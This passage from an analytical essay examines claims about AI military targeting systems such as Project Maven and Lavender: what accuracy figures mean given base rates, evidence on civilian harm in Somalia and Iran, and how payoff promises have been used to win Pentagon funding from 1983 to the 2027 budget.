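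Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the Pentagon uses AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when speed and scale did not win the war. The summary of *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), by the defense analyst John Arquilla, similarly says that strategic air power, "even AI-aided, failed yet again".

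The reply is that the software did its job and the strategy failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. A week before the ceasefire, Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026) made the same point about the whole military, which it said had done what it was asked to do while the administration had yet to say what winning would look like. In Hoover Institution's *Why the Iran War Failed* (2026), Michael McFaul and Matthew Turpin don't blame the targeting either. McFaul blames foreign policy blunders, and Turpin asks how the administration's decision-making let the Iranian government survive.

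This defense of Maven is largely right, because nobody designed the platform to decide whether bombing would reopen a strait. But if the strategy is responsible for the result, it would also deserve the credit for a success, so Maven's defenders cannot use the 13,000 targets as evidence that AI wins wars. They can credit the software only with a share of the targets struck, and that share has not been measured.

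Feldstein argues that a high count of targets does not amount to victory, and that AI made leaders more likely to confuse the two. The events of 2026 support the first claim, but history gives some reason to doubt the second. In 1991 some American planners, who had no Maven, hoped that bombing alone would drive Iraq out of Kuwait. After 38 days of nearly continuous bombing, the same length as Epic Fury, commanders still judged that they needed a ground offensive. Showing that AI made the confusion worse would require evidence from the 2026 decisions, such as a briefing that used the number of targets in place of a judgment about how Iran would respond.

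## Accuracy and civilian harm

Hitting many targets quickly is a payoff only if they are the right ones, so officials and vendors often add that AI makes targeting more accurate. Some also claim that it spares civilians. Officials and vendors usually state accuracy as a percentage but rarely explain what it is a percentage of.

### Four measures that people call accuracy

A force can do very well on one measure of accuracy or civilian harm and very badly on another. Detection accuracy is the share of everything the software examines that it labels correctly, while the share of correct alerts covers only what the software flagged. A weapon's hit rate is the share of shots that land on the aim point, whether or not a worthwhile target was there. Harm per strike is the number of civilians killed or injured divided by the number of strikes.

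The gap between detection accuracy and the share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the detector examines. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them missile launchers, and the software labels both launchers and ordinary vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time. It flags nine of the launchers and 99 of the 990 other vehicles, so staff receive 108 alerts, of which only nine, about 8 percent, are correct. Software that never flagged anything would have a detection accuracy of 99 percent, because it would be right about all 990 ordinary vehicles.

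In general,

share of correct alerts = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *d* is the share of real targets that the detector flags, *f* is the share of everything else that it flags, and *b* is the base rate. The table applies this to the same 90 percent detector in different places.

| Base rate | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

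Suppose staff throw out most of the false alerts and order 12 strikes, eight on launchers and four on trucks. Eleven missiles hit their aim points, and one misses a launcher. The six civilians in the trucks all die. The force can truthfully report that its detector is 90 percent accurate and its missiles hit 92 percent of the time, even though it aimed a third of its strikes at the wrong vehicles and killed one civilian for every two strikes.

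Checking each alert with another sensor removes most false alarms. If that check is also right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the software's, about 18 of the 108 alerts remain, and eight of them are launchers. One more independent check raises the share of correct alerts to 88 percent, but by then the force has missed nearly three of the ten launchers. These gains depend on the checks being independent. If everyone relies on the same outdated map, each check confirms the same error. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, raises a related worry in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describing AI targeting as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

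### The Patriot's score in 1991

The Patriot, an American air-defense missile, became famous in the 1991 Gulf War for shooting down Iraqi Scud missiles. In February 1991 President Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, or 98 percent. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The Army's estimate of successes fell to about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, and then in 1992 to 70 and 40 percent. GAO found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead in about 9 percent of the engagements.

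These figures all describe the same firings, but the scorers differed in what they counted as a success and how much proof they required. GAO's 9 percent is a minimum, because nobody had collected good data on many of the engagements. The 98 percent figure did not measure warheads destroyed, which is what people in Riyadh and Tel Aviv cared about.

### Project Maven's 80 percent

The first algorithm that Project Maven sent to the Middle East, in December 2017, marked objects in video from a small reconnaissance drone called ScanEagle. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that a week after the trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. The figure could mean that it found 80 percent of the objects, that 80 percent of its labels were right, or something else.

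Maven also reached Somalia that month and made a much worse impression there. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which describes how special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson explained part of the trouble in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it was "picking up everything".

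The same detector can score well or badly depending on how common its targets are. Suppose it finds 80 percent of vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. On a street where half the objects are vehicles, about 94 percent of its alerts are correct. Over scrubland where one object in 50 is a vehicle, only about 25 percent are correct. Video makes false alerts a bigger problem. At 30 frames a second, software that puts a false mark on one frame in a hundred produces 18 false marks a minute, and an analyst who has to watch them will soon want to turn it off.

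Base rates are only part of the explanation, because the models also got worse in unfamiliar places. By Manson's account, the first generation's detection accuracy fell below 30 percent in new terrain, and at times below 10 percent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that snow and tanks without turrets confused the algorithms in Ukraine. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 carefully labeled images, and the team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. Any accuracy figure for Maven therefore needs to come with the place, season and date of the measurement.

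Manson also published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts, in her 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The comparison omits false-alarm rates and the reason for using software, which is that people don't have time to look at everything.

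Suppose 10,000 images contain 100 tanks, and the analysts have time to look at 1,000 images. If they pick those at random, they see about ten tanks and recognize eight. If Maven screens all the images first, finds 60 of the tanks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other images, the analysts receive 555 images. They have time to look at all of them and recognize about 50 tanks, six times as many as they did alone, even though Maven is worse at recognizing tanks than they are. If Maven wrongly flagged 30 percent of the other images, the analysts would have time for only a third of the flagged images, but would still recognize about 17 tanks.

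This is a good argument for using Maven to search, even if Maven is no more accurate than people. But it holds only if analysts really look at what Maven finds. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Image recognition has improved a lot since these figures were produced, so they are poor evidence about the models that US forces used in Iran. The officials who publicized the strike totals there gave no detection or false-alarm rates. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the military can limit the errors fairly well. She thinks this needs continual testing.

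### Lavender's 90 percent

The Israeli system Lavender marked people instead of vehicles, which is a harder task. According to Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, notes in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people. Abraham's sources said that the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people and judged 90 percent of them to be linked to Hamas. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

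If the sources are right, the 90 percent is the share of alerts that were correct, because staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already marked. The number of people marked supports this reading. If the system had instead been right about 90 percent of everyone it examined, and had examined half a million men, 30,000 of them militants, it would have marked 27,000 militants and 47,000 other men. That total of 74,000 is twice the number reported. The 90 percent therefore already accounts for the base rate, which makes it a better result than 90 percent detection accuracy would be.

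An accuracy rate of 90 percent still means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked had no link to Hamas. The reviewers who checked the sample counted a link to Hamas as correct, which is a looser standard than being a fighter. Abraham's sources said the training data included some civil defense workers. The share of people marked correctly would also have dropped whenever commanders lowered the score needed to mark someone, and a check on an early sample would not have caught that.

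One intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Ten-minute checks would have taken 30 people the same five weeks, and the army's targeting division was more than large enough for that. The time saved by skipping a proper check was therefore small compared with what was at stake.

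Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant. Under that rule, even a system with no false alerts could have led to a very high civilian toll.

### AI guidance and Ukrainian drones

The boldest claim about hit rates is about the small attack drones that Ukrainian pilots steer by video. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous guidance raises the share of these drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

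Software can plausibly improve a drone's accuracy by guiding it after its radio link fails. A drone can lose the link as it drops toward its target, because hills and buildings block the signal and jammers are often close to what they protect. If the software locks on to the target while the pilot still has a picture, it can fly the last few hundred meters alone.

But guidance of this kind improves only the final approach. The hit rate is the share of drones that reach the final approach multiplied by the share of those that complete it. For guidance to raise the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, at least 75 percent of drones must already have been reaching the final approach without being stopped by bad weather, faulty parts, jamming on the way or failure to find the target. At least four out of five of those drones must then have failed at the end. That may be true on a heavily jammed stretch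 of the front, but it seems unlikely on average.

Field reports give different baselines. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets, which puts the old hit rate as high as 40 percent. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote the same year that 43 percent of its flights hit the intended target. The figure was between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to decline, for instance because of the weather. Even perfect guidance could raise a 43 percent hit rate by a factor of only about 2.3. Jajcay added that many of the hits were on targets that another weapon had already struck.

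The comparison should also include ways of beating jammers without AI. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fiber-optic cable, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands despite radio jamming. The cable's popularity is good evidence that lost links were a major cause of misses, and so indirect evidence for Bondar's claim. But some of the gain was available from the cable, without AI.

American experience has been discouraging. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked on the US drones she investigated, and she told Hendrix that a little sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Those machines and conditions differed from Ukraine's, and Ukrainian developers have had far more practice. A log of launches by the same crews on the same front, with the guidance on for some flights and off for others, would settle fairly quickly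 whether it improves accuracy.

### The claim that AI spares civilians

A Palantir spokesperson, asked about Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia, called the company's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, which could make commanders more confident of limiting the damage around targets. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the research organization CNA, argued that the debate had focused on keeping AI from being indiscriminate and neglected ways to use it to protect people.

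In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken his water containers for explosives. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. An object detector probably would not have corrected the main mistake, because it would have marked a car and several men, which the analysts already knew about. However, an Air Force investigation found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, so software that detects children might have prevented it.

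A correct detection can also lead to deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly marked a vehicle that the American staff had missed, and people judged it to be a threat. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts this from Manson's book and NPR's reporting. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review.

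The total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the harm per strike. If AI halves the harm per strike but triples the number of strikes, 50% more civilians will die. Kraus similarly argues that efficient targeting could prompt leaders to order more strikes. The harm also depends on the setting. Manson's sources told her that a missed shot at sea hits water, while one in a city hits civilians, so the same software could be acceptable in one place and reckless in the other.

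Reducing civilian harm also does not seem to have been Maven's main aim. Inside Story's review of Manson's book concludes that Maven's makers chiefly wanted to save soldiers' lives and gave little attention to civilian casualties. Maven could still protect civilians, but that shouldn't be assumed.

The public record doesn't allow the obvious test, which is to compare civilian harm per strike with and without AI. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars has reviewed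 hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found no examination of the technology used to choose targets.

That answer is hard to reconcile with what Manson was told, that a platform like Maven tags every piece of data and so could make strikes easier to audit. If the tags exist, the Pentagon can run the comparison at any time.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Without strike-by-strike records, the closest thing to a test is a before-and-after study of Somalia that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's main figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017.

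| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

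The study cannot show that Maven caused either increase, because the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* reports that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes and the standard of certainty, and let more junior commanders approve them. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes, and looser standards of certainty could also raise the deaths per strike.

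The timing also suggests that Maven was not the main cause of the rise in strikes. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reports that New America, a Washington think tank, counted 13 American strikes and raids in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. The number nearly tripled in 2017, but Maven did not arrive until December of that year and was then disconnected for some time. The military has not disclosed which later strikes used it, so the counts after its arrival mix strikes that used AI with strikes that did not.

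The rise in the rate may also be partly due to chance. It went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. A difference that large between groups of these sizes would occur by chance roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a few very deadly strikes can dominate the average. In 2026 the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

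The deaths are also hard to count. Airwars grades every report by the strength of its evidence. For the whole campaign since 2007, its page *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 deaths confirmed by the military or supported by two or more credible sources. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone, so they must include weaker reports. For the incidents that Airwars recorded in *Civilian Casualties* between February 1 and April 4, 2019, the minimum number of deaths is 22 if every report counts and six if only the two strongest grades do. Ten of the 22 come from a single disputed strike. The method of collecting reports also changed, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019.

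Other counts of the same campaign give far lower rates.

| Who counted | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Africa Command, to early 2020 | Hundreds, including raids | 2 | Less than 0.01 |
| New America, Trump's first term | 219 | 6 to 31 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2018 | 45 | 2 to 11 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Airwars, two years from December 2017 | 153 | At least 79 | 0.52 |

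The Intercept (2020) gives the command's figure, Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) gives New America's, and Airwars' *Somalia* gives the Bureau's. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), the command's defense was that the militant group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced local people into making false claims. That may well explain some reports, but it is a much less convincing defense of a total of two, which the military has since raised to five.

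Critics of Maven therefore can't use the study as proof that AI killed people. The headline on The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true but suggests that AI was the cause, and the article concedes that establishing AI's role is nearly impossible. It is equally wrong to credit AI with a gain just because the gain came after the software.

The study is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI spares civilians, because the recorded rate of harm rose when the claim implies it should have fallen. Maven might still have helped. If it cut deaths per strike by a quarter, other factors would have had to raise the rate from 0.39 to about 0.69. That could have happened, given how much the rules changed, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. To support the claim, its proponents would need to identify a set of strikes in which harm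 fell while the rules stayed the same.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the compound until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

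AI's part in the strike is disputed. FACT, a British organization, notes reports that the Maven Smart System was involved, which is plausible because Central Command was using it to prepare the first day's strikes. But a target can pass through Maven without AI having made the mistake. If an analyst listed the whole compound before the wall went up and nobody reviewed the entry, the error predates Project Maven, though software that later ranked the entry would have helped the military act on it quickly. An image-recognition failure looks less likely, because the building had once belonged to the base. The Pentagon could help clarify AI's role by publishing when the building entered the target list, who last reviewed the entry and what the software did with it.

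The strike was a success by some of the usual measures. It raised the hit rate if the missile landed on its aim point, and it added one to the number of targets struck. Averaged over the campaign's 13,000 targets, the 168 deaths come to about 0.013 per target, which looks tiny. A list of 13,000 targets that is 99.9 percent correct still contains 13 wrong entries, which can include a school.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, covers a September hearing in Washington on this danger. A fast Maven user spends 45 seconds on each target, which is too short to discover that a wall went up ten years ago unless the record already shows it. Computer vision software could compare a recent satellite image with the one on file and flag targets whose surroundings have changed, a check that people with thousands of entries to review will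 often skip. Whether AI makes another Minab more or less likely depends on whether forces use it for that check or only to get through the list faster.

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA study, has long argued that armed forces must also investigate their strikes afterwards, because aerial video misses many civilian deaths. In Afghanistan, American assessors using video often reported no civilian harm where people who later visited the site found some. A force that skips these investigations cannot know its rate of civilian harm, or whether a new tool has lowered it.

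*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. If the official toll falls over the next few years, someone will probably credit AI, though part of the drop will be due to uncounted deaths.

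## How the claims have been used to win funding

Officials promise payoffs to win funding and report findings after they have spent it. Nobody can check the promises when they are made, but the findings can be checked if the agency kept records. The initial funding pays for a prototype, which is used in a demonstration or a war. Officials then quote the best figure from the results when they ask for more money, often for a different system.

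Budgets also grow because of wars, elections and rivals, so an increase that follows a claim may have had another cause. A claim helped win funding only if it came before the decision, the people asking for the money used it, and the sum would have been smaller without it. The evidence for the last condition is nearly always indirect, because no one can observe what the budget would have been without the claim.

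### Three promises with dates

The Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, is the clearest case of a promise that won funding. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a "technology base" of better chips, parallel computers and software for speech and vision, and let uses emerge from it. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for that. Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding, bases its account largely on a 2002 history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who interviewed many of the people involved. By that account, Cooper thought a technology base meant little to anyone outside computing. Legislators would ask what new weapons it would give a commander, and when, and would need milestones to see whether the work was on time.

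Cooper had Clinton Kelly, a DARPA engineer, define three military applications, which became the centerpiece of the report DARPA took to Congress. Kahn thought it foolish to name the products of uncertain research in advance, but gave way.

| Application and customer | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate, Air Force | A "virtual crew member" that revises mission plans and takes spoken commands in the cockpit | Successful simulator demonstrations in 1988 and 1989, but no working system for aircraft |
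| Autonomous Land Vehicle, Army | A robot scout that drives more than 30 miles at up to nearly 40 miles an hour | About 12 miles an hour on a six-mile track with some obstacles; canceled in 1988 |
| Battle Management, Navy | Software that helps commanders track forces and plan operations | Software in use at Pearl Harbor by 1987 |

The dates and numbers made the promises look more solid than they were. Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what the land vehicle could achieve and by when, found their answers too conservative, and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

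Fear of Japanese competition helped to sell the program. In 1982 the Japanese government had started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse, and many Americans saw it as a threat to their lead in computing. Kahn's plans had grown out of research that DARPA had funded since the 1960s, but the Japanese project gave the program a rival. DARPA's 1983 plan even used the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology", which is almost the name of the Tokyo institute that ran the Japanese project. Arguing for funding on the basis of a rival's progress required no estimate of payoff, and nobody could test the argument until the rival finished. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the conversing machines that had alarmed Washington.

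### What the three applications delivered

The land vehicle shows how a program can meet its targets and still fail. DARPA moved the first demonstration up by six months, to May 1985, and the vehicle followed 1,000 meters of road in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. It also passed the next test. DARPA invited the press and added more demonstrations, and the contractor, Martin Marietta, spent most of its effort on getting through the next one. One supplier's obstacle-avoidance software worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. Even so, an official could have given Congress a list of milestones the vehicle had met by 1986.

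After a demonstration in November 1987, a panel reviewed the program, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University criticized it as "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and canceled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army, its intended customer, had never asked for a robot scout and had not helped pay for its early development.

The Pilot's Associate had a keener customer in the Air Force. In a March 1988 simulation, the software diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack, although it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The Air Force hoped to have it in aircraft within three years. By about 1991 it was clear that the software could not do some essential things, such as recognize certain maneuvers and predict where they would lead. Its Air Force managers wrote that the program "often needed nonexistent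 technology to implement the design", which they considered useful because it showed researchers what to work on. The two main contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell, had agreed to pay half of the development costs because they expected an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter, a much larger contract that the demonstrations were also meant to help them win.

Battle Management came closest to delivering what was promised. Developers set up a test system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the data that headquarters received. Naval officers used it and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987 some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes. This finding is better than most recent ones because it covers real work and gives the earlier time for comparison. But 90 minutes is the best case, and Good Science Project gives no figures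 on the quality of the plans. DARPA's directors used the success to persuade Washington that their research was saving taxpayers money, although the finding measured only time.

Promising military applications probably increased the funding. By this account, Kahn's version of nearly the same program was impossible to sell, while the version with applications won DARPA a larger computing budget. This comparison relies on participants' memories, though, and Congress never voted on Kahn's version. Cooper also requested the money during the Reagan administration's military buildup, when most defense budgets were rising.

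The applications received little of the money they helped to win. DARPA's main contracts for the Pilot's Associate came to $22 million and the first phase of the land vehicle cost just over $13 million, together about 3.5 percent of $1 billion. Even with Battle Management and the supporting research included, much of the budget went to the chips, computers and general research that Kahn had wanted to fund all along.

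The field also lost support because of its unkept promises. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office, decided that AI was not "the next wave", and made deep cuts to AI funding.

### The planning programs

DARPA's next military AI program, a planning initiative run with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, was much smaller. It produced DART and received about $66 million for 1989 to 1998, or less than $7 million a year. Its organizers designed it to produce findings. Research groups first combined their software in joint experiments, and the better results went into a series of "integrated feasibility demonstrations" for military users.

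The opening paragraphs of Tate's 1996 preface include the claim that DART had repaid decades of AI research. By then the initiative was in its third and last phase, and the sponsors had committed money to all three. The claim could not have helped win funding for the first phase, which began before DART existed. It could have influenced funding for the later phases, but nothing in the preface, which was not a budget request, indicates that it did. The preface did circulate the claim among the researchers and officials who would propose and approve the next programs.

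In the late 1990s DARPA followed the initiative with the Advanced Logistics Program, which tried to plan and track the supply of a large force with many cooperating software agents, each responsible for a unit or a task. Its successor, Ultralog, tried to make such a network survive a war. The network was meant to lose no more than 20 percent of its capabilities and 30 percent of its performance over 180 days of major combat, even if it lost up to 45 percent of its computers and links. Testers could check this by switching off 45 percent of the machines and measuring what was left, so it was a much better promise than a saving of unstated size. Both programs began after the payback story was in circulation, and their sponsors may well have heard it, but that does not show that it won them any money.

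### Maven's contracts

In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower, so calling this "a $1.3 billion contract" slightly exaggerates its value.

Several payoff claims came before the increase, including the report that one targeter could approve 80 targets an hour and the comparison of 20 soldiers with 2,000. Officials justified the increase by citing growing demand from the military commands. The claims may have contributed indirectly, if commanders asked for Maven because they had heard about the 20 soldiers. But James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference that Harper covered that people want Maven "once they see the power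 of it". This suggests that seeing the software mattered more than the statistics.

An order in March 2026 gave staff until the end of September to make Maven a program of record. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported an earlier complaint that Congress was obstructing the Pentagon as it divided the project among its offices. The 2026 order came during the first weeks of the Iran war, but it cannot have rested on the total of 13,000 targets, which Central Command did not reach until April. The strikes of the first days may have helped, or officials may have prepared the change before the war and signed it when nobody was likely to object. The new status should make Maven's funding steadier, but also easier for Congress to question or cut.

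### AI and autonomy in the 2027 budget

The largest new request is for computers. Under its "AI Arsenal" plan, the Pentagon would build secure, government-owned data centers and fill them with AI supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts planned spending for fiscal 2027 at $29.5 billion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years, within $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a single procurement line of $4.2 billion, for a program that received nothing in the two previous years. The three figures probably cover different periods and accounts, but someone writing about the AI Arsenal could cite any of them, and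 the largest is 11 times the smallest.

Officials justified this money by need rather than by a measured payoff. The budget documents describe a move away from "scattered clusters" of processors, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the investment would build a "strategic advantage". Mazol explained that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made his claim about Maven and the 13,000 targets at the same conference where Mazol called the program one of the department's main legislative goals. Stanley used the total as proof of success and also to argue for future work, asking whether supply chains could sustain such a pace for months or years.

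The strike total is weak support for the AI Arsenal. American forces reached it with the computers they already had, so it does not suggest that a shortage of computing power held them back. Supporters can fairly reply that newer models and a growing number of users will need much more computing power, but the strike total is not evidence for that forecast.

The timing is also evidence against a causal link. The Pentagon published the request in late April, two weeks after the ceasefire, and could hardly have designed a program of that size in that time. As in 1983, the case for funding relied partly on the threat from a rival. In *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization*, the Pentagon news service's report on the announcement, Lopez (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that earlier administrations had underinvested "while our enemies grew stronger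 and more dangerous".

The request for autonomous systems grew even faster. *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, an unofficial guide to the budget, shows the budget of the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which buys drones and similar systems, rising from $225 million to $53.6 billion in a year. No claim about the payoff of drones, including the reported jump in hit rates in Ukraine, comes close to implying a budget more than 230 times as large.

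Much of this money depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion through reconciliation. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the spending bills doubted there would be another such bill for defense. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* again criticized one-time money, noting that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

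The senators also concluded that the operations of 2026 demonstrated the skill of American troops but exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the senators' draft provides $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster production, and $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. The $6.2 billion includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group, less than 6 percent of what the administration requested for it. The campaign struck 13,000 targets and used up a great many bombs and missiles, which these senators saw as a stronger reason to buy more munitions than to buy software.

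The war also took money away from software. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), Adam Lackey, whose company Onebrief sells AI planning tools to the military, explains that commands buy most such tools from the accounts that also pay for training, maintenance and operations. The Iran campaign drained those accounts. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, but the request had no line for AI software. Lackey discloses his interest in getting one, and his details can be checked against the request.

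Only one recent payoff claim seems to have directly changed funding, and the change was a cut. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary* objects that the House bill lets Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on a "false assumption of savings" from AI tools. This is an opposition party's description, and $1 billion is only about a tenth of one percent of the bill. Still, it shows that when officials claim savings, legislators can take the money out before anyone has measured them. If the savings don't exist, the department has to find the $1 billion somewhere else. That may be one reason officials now talk more about speed and targets than about money.

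| Funding decision | Did a payoff claim come first? | Did the people asking for money use it? | Did it change the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Yes, three promises | Yes, as the centerpiece | Probably raised it |
| Planning initiative, 1989–98 | Only before the later phases | No evidence | No evidence |
| Maven ceiling, 2025 | Yes | They cited demand | Perhaps, by attracting users |
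| Maven program of record, 2026 | Yes, but not the 13,000 targets | Unknown | Gave it a budget line; Congress sets the amount |
| AI Arsenal request, fiscal 2027 | Yes | Alongside the request, not as its basis | No evidence |
| Autonomy request, fiscal 2027 | Yes, about drones in Ukraine | Unknown | No evidence |
| House cut for AI savings, fiscal 2027 | Yes, a promise of savings | Yes, according to Democrats | Lowered it by up to $1 billion |

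### What the auditors found

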